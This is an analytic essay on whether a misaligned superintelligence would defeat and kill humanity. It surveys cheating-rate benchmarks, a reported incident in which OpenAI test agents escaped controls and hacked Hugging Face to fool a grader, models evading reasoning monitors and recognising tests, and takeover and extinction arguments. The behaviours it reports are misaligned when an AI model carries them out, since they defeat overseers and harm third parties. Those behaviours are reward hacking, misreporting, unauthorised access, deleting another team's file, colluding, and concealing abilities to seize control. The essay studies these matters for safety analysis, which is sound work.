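This bears directly on the premise about wrong goals, because a narrow fault in training had a broad effect. The researchers had made the fault more likely by first giving the model documents that described ways to cheat. They mostly prevented the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, although it kept cheating. What the model learned from being rewarded apparently depended on whether it was breaking a rule at the time. Anthropic reported a similar spread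 from cheating to more serious misbehaviour in August 2026, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Newer models vary widely in how much they cheat. The security company Gray Swan measures cheating by 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It runs each model through 25 scenarios, which it keeps private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary that it shouldn't. Some of the results from Gray Swan, Faisal and InternetUA follow.

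| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Some of the most capable models cheat least, so greater ability doesn't always bring more cheating. The rates also combine different kinds of fault. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent may have had a wrong goal or may have been careless, and these two explanations have very different implications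 for the conditional claim.

Cheating can be much more common when the task is to break into a computer system. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they honestly solved only 26.1%. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four showed cases in which the instructions increased cheating. The models also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's own infrastructure.

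British evaluators found similar behaviour in the summer of 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK AI Security Institute tested cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A few weeks later, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) described a British evaluation in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online.

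### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger incident occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The company had reduced its usual safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round those controls, set up an unauthorised message board, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face.

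Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

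The agents were trying to pass their test. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way, and before the incident no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. The agents soon worked out how to get the correct answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated grader would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn about the grader so that they could fool it. The grader did not check their methods, so by OpenAI's account this effort did not raise their scores.

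Wijk and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing for several motives per agent. It classified 97 as looking for information about the grader or access to it, 89 for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 for shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and they warn that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident.

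The figure of 66 matters most for the premise about power. Many agents had no clear idea how getting further into Hugging Face would help them, but hoped to find something useful to the group. The instrumental convergence thesis describes this behavior, in which an agent gains access now because it may be useful later. No one had asked the agents to do this. But they showed little sign of self-preservation, which is usually listed among the same drives. Several agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, or end their run early, so that the others could learn something. An agent that values its survival only as a means to a goal might well do this if others would keep pursuing that goal. Even so, the case only partly fits Omohundro's list of drives.

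Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But these doubts usually didn't change what the agents did. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

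OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. Nobody directed the attack, but the conditions strongly favoured it, because the agents had hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and enough computing time to keep trying for days.

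In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the findings "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. Gowers began his essay on extinction risk before he knew about what he calls the incident's "more disturbing aspects", and he discarded that early draft. Their reaction seems fair with regard to the agents' goals and persistence. However, Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done anything more harmful under other conditions. That question matters more for the claim that building an agent smarter than its makers makes catastrophe near-certain.

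### Steady pursuit or a hot mess

An AI could fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing, or by behaving erratically and pursuing nothing in particular. The conditional claim is mainly about the steady kind of failure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is all *bias*. If its answers scatter, the error is largely *variance*. The two add up:

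error = bias² + variance.

They define *incoherence* as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when none is.

The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, general knowledge and programming. In every case, mistakes were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy.

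In a further experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a simple program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, they got better at aiming for the right point faster than they got better at heading there consistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

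Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a larger model cuts the error due to bias from 0.30 to 0.04 and the error due to variance from 0.10 to 0.06. Total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but incoherence rises from 25% to 60%. The larger model is less erratic than the smaller one in absolute terms, and would be better at carrying out a plan, good or bad. An optimist can answer that its consistent errors have shrunk even more.

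Hägele and colleagues point out a more important limit. They believe their tasks had no meaningful fault in the training target. They worry that if the target is badly specified, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve, because the models will get better at hitting the wrong target. Reward hacking is a failure of that kind, and they conclude that research on it has become more important.

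The Hugging Face incident had features of both kinds of failure. The agents got in each other's way, forgot their own objections and spent days on a check that didn't exist. Yet as a group they kept working towards a passing score for several days, and agents near the end of their runs handed their notes to others. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many attempts at a question reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts, though they consider this impractical for actions in the world, which often can't be undone. A large group of agents can get some of the same benefit because others can continue when one fails. The erratic behaviour of individual agents is therefore only limited reassurance if developers run thousands of them.

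### Models that recognise a test

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of OpenAI's next major model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. This is a large improvement on a serious fault, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it was also training its models not to repeat, so the result is weaker evidence about faults nobody has seen yet.

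OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, are mixed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reports scores close to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests and fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes findings from OpenAI's safety report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested and, on some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

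A model that recognises tests makes good results less informative. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model is well aligned or that it is misaligned, and that a well-aligned model would pass a certain test 99% of the time. If a misaligned model can't recognise the test and passes only half the time, then a pass raises the probability that the model is aligned to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.50) ≈ 66%.

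Suppose an aligned model passes a test 99% of the time, and a misaligned model passes 95% of the time because it usually recognises the test. If the model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned before the test, a pass raises the probability that it is aligned only from 50% to about 51%, or 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95).

A model can recognise a test without faking good behaviour, and many tests are artificial enough that any careful reader would notice. Awareness of being tested also makes bad results harder to interpret. A model that treats the emails about the affair as fiction may threaten blackmail because the plot seems to call for it, but behave better with a real supervisor.

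### Two readings of the evidence

People who find MIRI's argument convincing stress that no developer wanted agents that break into another company's systems or deny having cheated. Developers rewarded success, and some models learned to achieve it in ways their developers had forbidden. The agents also looked for access and credentials as a means to a modest goal, without being specially trained to seek power. People who accept the argument see this as a reason to fear what flawed training would produce in a system that, unlike these, people couldn't stop.

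On the other reading, bad behaviour is a defect that depends on how companies train and deploy their models, and the worst performers could copy the best. Researchers often obtained the misbehaviour by creating situations that encouraged it, for example by giving the model a secret it could exploit or a task it could not complete. A clearer instruction removed most of the resistance to shutdown. Cheating rates vary widely between developers, and OpenAI reduced one serious fault from 48% to 0% within months.

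The evidence supports both readings of today's agents. It rules out the views that training reliably gives an AI the goals its makers intended and that misbehaviour stays the same whatever developers do. Neither result shows what a much stronger system would do. A fall in measured cheating could mean that training has replaced a bad goal with a good one, or that it has taught the model which kinds of cheating get caught. These outcomes would look alike on the tests that developers train against, and a more capable model should be better at recognising those tests.

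Current agents also have little chance of taking over, so the lack of attempts is what we would expect from either an aligned agent or a misaligned one that understands its position. On the other hand, the worst behaviour on record was only meant to get a passing score, and agents that break rules for that may have no goal that permanent control over people would help them reach.

No one can convert the measured rates into a probability of catastrophe. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, that doesn't mean it has a 0.8% chance of seizing control when it can, because the rate is an average over minor offences in situations that researchers could safely stage. The claim that catastrophe is near-certain concerns what an agent smarter than its makers would do when it could seize control, and none of these tests put a model in that position.

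## Could humans stop it, and would they survive losing?

The premise about conflict is that people couldn't stop a misaligned superintelligence and would die if it won. These two claims need separate arguments, because humans could survive a *takeover*, in which AI systems permanently take control of the future from them. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the first claim among the questions the book leaves open.

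### A nation of fast scientists

As a minimum, MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal human speed. In one week they would do 10,000 weeks of thinking:

10,000 ÷ 52 ≈ 192 years.

MIRI rounds this to two hundred years. In one respect that understates the AI's advantage, because human scientists don't work around the clock. Ten thousand weeks of nonstop work contain as many hours as about 800 years of 40-hour weeks. MIRI concludes that the AI would win because it would have better technology, as a 21st-century army would against an 11th-century one.

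However, the calculation gives years of thought, which MIRI calls years of "scientific progress". MIRI concedes that the two differ, since new technology usually needs physical tests. Suppose a project takes people ten years, eight spent thinking and two waiting for tests. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast would finish the thinking in seven hours but still wait two years for the tests, so it would complete the project only five times as fast as people.

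MIRI replies that a fast-thinking AI would arrange its work to need fewer tests. Google's programmers try out several designs a day because testing is quick and cheap. Engineers who build space probes plan carefully and run simulations because each real test is slow and expensive. Every test would be slow to a superintelligence, so it would plan all its work the way those engineers do. It would also favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which allow faster experiments. If this removed nine-tenths of the testing in the example, the AI would finish the project in about ten weeks, 50 times as fast as people would.

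A lead of that size could decide a conflict, but how much testing an AI could skip varies from field to field. Nobody can simulate a process accurately before measuring the quantities the simulation depends on. The figure of 10,000 is also questionable. MIRI supports it by comparing the switching speeds of transistors and synapses, but a large model needs an enormous number of switching operations to produce a single word.

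### Chess without a queen

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, compares the conflict to a chess game. A program on a laptop will beat any human player, and Russell asks us to imagine the world as a larger board on which machines make better moves than we do. MIRI uses the same comparison but thinks the real contest would be even more one-sided, because the world offers far more ways to attack than a chessboard.

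In an ordinary game of chess, though, both sides start with the same pieces. A program trained to play without its queen can beat many club players, especially in fast games. But a grandmaster with time to think should win nearly every game by trading pieces until the extra queen is decisive. The program can win from so far behind only if its opponent makes mistakes.

In a conflict with a superintelligence, people would start with a much bigger advantage than an extra queen, since they control every power station, factory and army. But they might not use it as well as a grandmaster would, because decisions would be spread across thousands of governments and companies that might not agree there was a conflict. A chess program also can't persuade its opponent to give it a rook, whereas companies are already putting AI agents in charge of valuable systems. MIRI expects a superintelligence to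 hide its abilities and make itself indispensable until it can strike decisively. It could prepare many approaches at once and would need only one to work.

On the other hand, a chess program knows all the rules, sees the whole board, and may have practised on millions of games. An AI planning a takeover would have to guess at much of its situation and couldn't rehearse against its real opponents. A failed attempt might also alert people to the danger while they could still respond.

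There is probably a *capability threshold*, a level of ability above which an AI agent could defeat human attempts to stop it. The threshold falls when people give AI systems more control and rises when people improve their defences.

### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related objection in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment. They think people can limit an AI's power even as its capability grows, through measures such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. They also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a very clever AI could not easily gain control through persuasion.

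*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates intelligence from resources, authority and coordination. A model that can only describe an operation poses a different risk once someone connects it to a service that carries the operation out, even though the model hasn't changed. A high score on a reasoning test therefore can't show that a system is dangerous, and a fairly limited system can still do great damage if people give it an important enough job.

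In response to proposals to confine AI, MIRI argues that an AI buried deep underground with no network connection would be safe but useless. People build AI to have a large effect on the world, so its owners will give it the access it needs. Sienicki and Sienicki partly agree. They warn that the limits on a system when it is first deployed are incomplete evidence about its later limits, and that a system may have more technical access than anyone authorised. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had such unauthorised access. A human reviewer may not help much if approval has become routine.

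Intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, which is good reason to doubt that an AI slightly cleverer than its makers would defeat everyone else. That point is less reassuring if the AI outperforms all of humanity and already runs much of the economy, because by then people would have handed it much of the power.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) also focus on an AI's power instead of its intelligence, and they conclude there is reason to worry. They call an AI *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, and if people couldn't stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to. They name three abilities that might be enough to make an AI prepotent.

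- Technological autonomy: the system does research and engineering better than all the world's top experts together.
- Replication speed: it copies itself and uses up resources faster than people can intervene.
- Social acumen: it manipulates nations into giving up control of their resources.

A prepotent AI needn't be superintelligent. Critch and Krueger point out that a virus can destroy a large animal without being smarter than the animal in any sense, because it only has to get past the immune system.

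### Rivals and dependence

The first very powerful AI probably wouldn't be the only one for long. Critch and Krueger expect its makers to sell copies and other groups to reproduce its abilities. Some people find this reassuring, since an AI that tried to seize control would face others of similar strength. As long as no single system could dominate, each would also have reason to bargain with people.

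But a balance of power mainly protects those who have power. Suppose two AI factions each control 40% of the world's resources and people control the other 20%. If the factions fight each other, each expects to end up with 30%. If they divide the human share between them, each gets 50%. People's best hope is that one faction will want them as allies, because that faction and the humans would together hold 60%. A faction would want this alliance only while the human share is useful in a fight.

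The factions might also not be rivals. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were nearly all copies of one model, and they cooperated, some to their own detriment. Rivalry can be dangerous too. Critch and Krueger cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing trading programs helped cause a sudden fall in the American stock market that none of their owners wanted.

An AI would also need electricity, chips and repairs, all of which depend on human workers. If it killed them too early, it would shut itself down. This is a strong objection to stories in which a program wipes out humanity within days. It is weaker against a patient AI, which could cooperate until robots were able to do the work, so how much this need protects people depends on how quickly automation advances. People can also come to depend on AI. MIRI warns that AI will become harder to shut down as the economy comes to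 rely on it, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation could have full authority to switch a system off but no acceptable way to keep essential services going without it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual pessimistic conclusion that it would be "virtually impossible" for people to regain control once a misaligned superintelligence had acted against them. That conclusion is plausible if, as the argument assumes, the AI has already improved itself far beyond human level. But an AI just above the level of its makers would be at a large disadvantage, and people could well win.

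### Routes to extinction

If an AI did win, MIRI sees three ways in which people might die.

- Use of resources: people need air, water, sunlight and food, and an AI could use the same matter and energy for something else.
- Removal of rivals: people who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, so the first has reason to get rid of them.
- Side effects of industry: machines that build more machines could multiply until their heat and waste made the planet uninhabitable, perhaps within months.

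None of these requires an AI to hate people. MIRI compares people to crabgrass on a construction site. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares says that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI wouldn't leave the Earth alone just because space contains far more energy and material. It could use both the Sun and the Earth's living things, and it would have reason to harvest the biosphere whenever that yielded more energy than the harvesting used. Even if it left the biosphere alone, enclosing the Sun to collect its light would freeze the Earth. Soares also thinks killing people would be easier for an AI than watching them forever in case they built a competitor. A commenter disputes this, arguing that even several superintelligent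 guards for each person would use little energy compared with what a human body needs to stay alive.

Critch and Krueger's Human Fragility Argument gives a more general reason to expect extinction. People can live only within narrow limits of temperature, air pressure and radiation. They need oxygen, liquid water and complex food, and many substances poison them. Machines can already work on the seabed and on Mars. Most possible future states of the Earth would kill people, so an AI that transformed the planet without trying to make it safe for them would probably kill them.

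The argument doesn't depend on any single disaster being likely. Suppose human life depends on 20 conditions, and a vast, careless change to the planet leaves each of them with a 90% chance of staying within bearable limits. If the chances are independent, people survive with probability

0.9^20 ≈ 12%.

This is persuasive as a claim about careless change. But Critch and Krueger also compare an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet, and that comparison has the same weakness as the counting argument about goals. Developers don't pick an AI at random, and even a badly aligned one might have learned to keep the air breathable. Critch and Krueger say that the risk depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, but they don't estimate how much would be enough. Still, human industry has damaged the climate even though its owners breathe the same air as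 everyone else, and owners that didn't need air would have less reason to be careful.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could be involved in the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill. The five categories are deaths that nobody intended, and deaths intended by states, by other institutions such as companies, by individuals, or by AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the earliest one on this list. An intention to kill some people counts even if the rest die as an unplanned consequence.

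The conditional claim covers only part of this list. An AI eliminating people as rivals belongs in the last category, while deaths from the waste heat of its industry could belong in the first. Wars between states, terrorism and attacks by companies could happen even if every AI did exactly what its user wanted. They are reasons to worry about AI, but they don't support the claim that a misaligned agent would kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman present their scenarios as possibilities that people can work to prevent, and give no probabilities.

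### Would an AI trade with people?

An AI might spare people because they could be useful to it. The economist David Ricardo showed in the 19th century that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The gain depends on *comparative advantage*, meaning who gives up less to do a given job.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 1,000 machine parts or inspect 100 buildings, and a person can design one part or inspect one building. The AI gives up ten parts for each building it inspects, while the person gives up only one. If the person does the inspecting in exchange for, say, six parts per building, both gain. The AI saves four parts on each building, and the person gets six parts for an hour in which they could have designed one.

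Now suppose the AI learns to inspect 10,000 buildings an hour. In the time one inspection takes, it could design only a tenth of a part, so it won't trade more than that for an inspection. The person is now better off designing parts, but an hour of their work is worth one part at most. If they need the equivalent of five parts an hour to stay alive, they will starve despite having a comparative advantage in design. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the general point that the theory shows who should do which job to get the most output, but doesn't guarantee anyone enough to live on. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, though mostly hopeful about people working alongside AI, agrees that the theory doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains.

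Trade also assumes that neither side can take what it wants. Suppose the AI could make 50 parts an hour with the energy used for the person's food and land. Even if the person's work were worth ten parts an hour to the AI, it would gain 40 an hour by taking the energy and losing the worker. MIRI's answer to the trade argument is that people stopped "trading" with horses after the invention of the car, and turned many of the surplus animals into glue. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* also argues that nobody has to pay a worker they can coerce or rob.

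The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks people are in a better position than horses were. He discusses the comparison in *What About The Horses?* (2025), a reply to critics of his earlier post, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. In the earlier post, he argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI systems, so people can specialise and trade with them. He admits that this argument is plausible and supported by history but "not a mathematical deduction". The post also relies on people owning the AIs and spending the profits on things other people make. That may be a good forecast of an economy in which human property rights hold, but a takeover would end those rights.

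Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would find people worth employing, even if they needed very few resources. On the page *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* in their online supplement, they point out that a chess program now plays worse with a person's help than alone, and that doctors who work with a diagnostic AI often do worse than the AI by itself. On another page, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they consider an AI that values truth. They argue that a crowd of free and healthy people would not be the most efficient source of truths, however the AI measured them, so it would keep people alive and well only if it cared about them.

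Their argument is convincing once an AI can take what it wants, but trade might help before then. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends paying AI systems for their work, training them to be very averse to risk, and creating institutions that give AIs reason to trust contracts with people. These measures are meant to make cooperation more attractive than attempting a takeover, so they can work only while people are strong enough to make an attempt risky.

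### The price of sparing people

An AI with no use for people might still spare them if it cared about them slightly and sparing them took few enough resources. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues this in a comment on Soares's post. He thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and considers 99% far too high.

Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable would mainly delay its expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on preserving nature and on honouring gods that most people don't believe in. If an AI's preferences were anywhere near as messy as a human's, one of them might well be worth that small a share of its resources.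 Christiano says he doesn't know of any plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident that an AI wouldn't care at all.

Soares answers that he was explaining what a completely indifferent AI would do, and that whether an AI would be indifferent is a separate question. He also thinks that making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. An AI that cared about something resembling humans might replace them with an improved copy, which Soares would still count as killing them. He says he isn't highly confident that humanity would be denied even a small future, and that he has given the question little thought because he is mostly concerned with who controls the rest of the universe.

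The AI also might not spare humans even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. If it could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be a whole galaxy. An AI that wanted each additional galaxy as much as the last would spare humans only if it valued their survival more than a galaxy. Christiano's comparison works better for an AI that, like most people, cares less about each further gain once it has a lot.

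Ryan Greenblatt puts numbers on these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. Given a takeover by misaligned AIs, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, and puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25%. He thinks it is about 85% likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared a little or because some other powerful party would reward it for doing so. There is about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves

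0.85 × 0.8 = 68%

for cases in which a small motive exists and suffices. After some adjustments, including for the chance of a much stronger motive, he gives a 15% chance that industrial expansion would cause extinction. An AI that actively wanted to kill people, or do something to them that amounted to killing them, adds about 4%. The takeover itself adds roughly another 5%, since an AI might kill people to win or to stay in control.

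Greenblatt gives several reasons why a small motive to protect people might not be enough. An AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or it might never get round to such a minor priority. Or several AIs might be racing to expand, and any that slowed down to protect people would lose a large share to its competitors. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. So although competition could keep any one AI from taking over, it might make a takeover deadlier if one happened.

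A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepts most of the reasoning but puts the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%. The commenter argues that developers skilled enough to instil lasting concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover as well. If the chance is 12% instead of 85%, and a small motive is still enough four times out of five, it saves people in only about 10% of takeovers. Most of the disagreement about extinction is therefore about how likely a machine that doesn't yet exist is to care about people, which no experiment has measured.

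Christiano's position seems stronger than Soares's on this point. An AI would need to care about people only a little to spare them, and AI systems learn from an enormous amount of writing in which human lives matter. Soares is right that an AI could have preferences about humans without wanting them to fare well. But that is a reason to be unsure what a victorious AI would do, and it isn't enough to show that extinction is near-certain.

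### Extinction or loss of control

People who survived a takeover might not live well. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, or preserve them only as computer simulations of their brains, because either would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. The AI could treat people more generously, but they would have no way to make it do so.

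Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include wider kinds of collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki separate extinction from two other permanent outcomes. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, they lose all meaningful influence over the future, though they may remain healthy and prosperous. This could happen without a conflict, if people delegated one decision after another until they had no practical way to take back control.

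Extinction requires the most evidence of the three. Humans live in many places and can adapt, so showing that an AI would cause a global disaster doesn't show that it would kill everyone. An AI with complete control could hunt down the survivors or make the planet uninhabitable, but it would need a reason to do so, or at least no reason to refrain.

The choice of outcome makes a large difference to the conditional claim. Suppose that a misaligned superintelligence has a 95% chance of taking over. If permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe, then the chance of catastrophe is 95%. With Greenblatt's estimate that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, the chance of extinction is

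0.95 × 0.25 ≈ 24%.

If the chance of takeover is 95%, the chance of extinction is above 90% only if more than 94.7% of takeovers would kill everyone (0.9 ÷ 0.95). Someone could therefore accept all of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims about an AI's goals and who would win, and still reject the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Greenblatt and Soares both think it would be terrible for humanity to lose control of the future, even if people survived. A commenter on Soares's post replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who tells them they will almost certainly die should have good grounds. There are considerably better grounds for expecting humans to lose control permanently than for expecting them all to die.

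## Would there be only one chance to get it right?

Engineers make most new technology safe by trial and error. If that worked for superintelligence, not knowing how to give it the right goals would be a temporary problem. In "AGI Ruin", the list of difficulties on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that trial and error wouldn't work, and that practically all of the real lethality comes from not being able to use it. He thinks people would solve alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, and could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future. But he doubts that anyone will find the solutions before someone first runs an AI that could take over.

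### Training on weak systems, relying on strong ones

Developers can't train an AI on a real attempt to kill everyone, because if the attempt succeeded, nobody would be left to correct the weights. So they have to train a system too weak to be a threat and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to a stronger one. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect it won't.

Conditions change as an AI becomes more capable, because it gains options it lacked before and probably new ways of thinking. A fault may therefore appear only at higher ability, or return after developers have corrected it.

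Some faults may appear only late in an AI's development. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that pretends to be more aligned than it is. If we guess that this fault appears about midway through the sequence of problems, then about half of them will appear after it. An AI may not get a real opportunity to kill and replace its programmers until it is already dangerous. Researchers can try to provoke late problems early, but this protects them only if they foresee all the lethal ones, produce them in the laboratory, and find solutions that still work on the stronger system.

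Good behaviour under observation is also weak evidence that an AI is safe. An AI that understands its situation can mislead people, even about whether it has that understanding. MIRI's essay compares testing such an AI to testing a candidate for high office by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

A commenter under the essay explains how testing an AI would differ from testing a car or a satellite. Crash tests reveal a lot about a new car because the cars on the road are nearly exact copies of the ones tested. Satellites are harder to test, since a vacuum chamber on Earth still has gravity, but many work the first time. An AI would be like a satellite that runs different code in "test mode" and "launch mode", and its builders could use only test mode until it was in orbit.

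The comparison shows why more testing might not help, but it assumes that the AI has something to hide. Yudkowsky's claim that half the problems come after deception is also only a guess for someone who knows nothing else about the order. Some current models deny having cheated, so deception has already appeared in systems that can't take over. Researchers can study at least this one hard problem while their mistakes are survivable. Paul Christiano, whom a commenter quotes in the same discussion, agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant nobody can learn anything from experiments and failures beforehand.

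### Crossing human level one skill at a time

The argument is simplest if AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in a single step, but AI's abilities have developed unevenly. According to Live Science, OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Two months earlier, other OpenAI agents spent days trying to fool a grader that wasn't checking their methods. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* considers the possibility that AIs with such "spiky" abilities will beat experts in particular contests because they are massively superhuman in some ways, despite being idiotic in others.

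A takeover would need many skills, and an AI couldn't manage it until it was good enough at all of them. If AI passed people at hacking in 2026, at engineering in 2028 and at long-term strategy in 2032, people would have six years of experience with superhuman AI hackers before they faced a system that was better at all three, though those hackers could do serious damage in the meantime.

An uneven rise makes the threshold less sharp but doesn't remove it. If an AI's chance of taking over grows slowly from zero to near-certainty, at some point it becomes high enough to matter, and the developers may not know when that happens.

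If AI capabilities rise gradually, developers might at least get warnings. An AI willing to rebel with a 1% chance of success would probably do so early and fail, and developers could learn from the attempt. But if they retrain or discard every system that rebels too soon, the misaligned systems that remain may be those that wait until they are more likely to succeed.

### Go, chess and dogs

MIRI expects AI to spend little time near human level. It writes that once AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it, and that this pattern is almost too common to mention. Its main example is Go. Within a year, AI went from having never won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of human games or strategy, and after three days it was far better than any person.

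Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, replied in the essay's comments that the claim seemed false so far for Go, chess, mathematics, essays, programming, recognising dogs in pictures and shopping online. The claim fits Go only if playing "at all" means beating one of the thousand best professionals.

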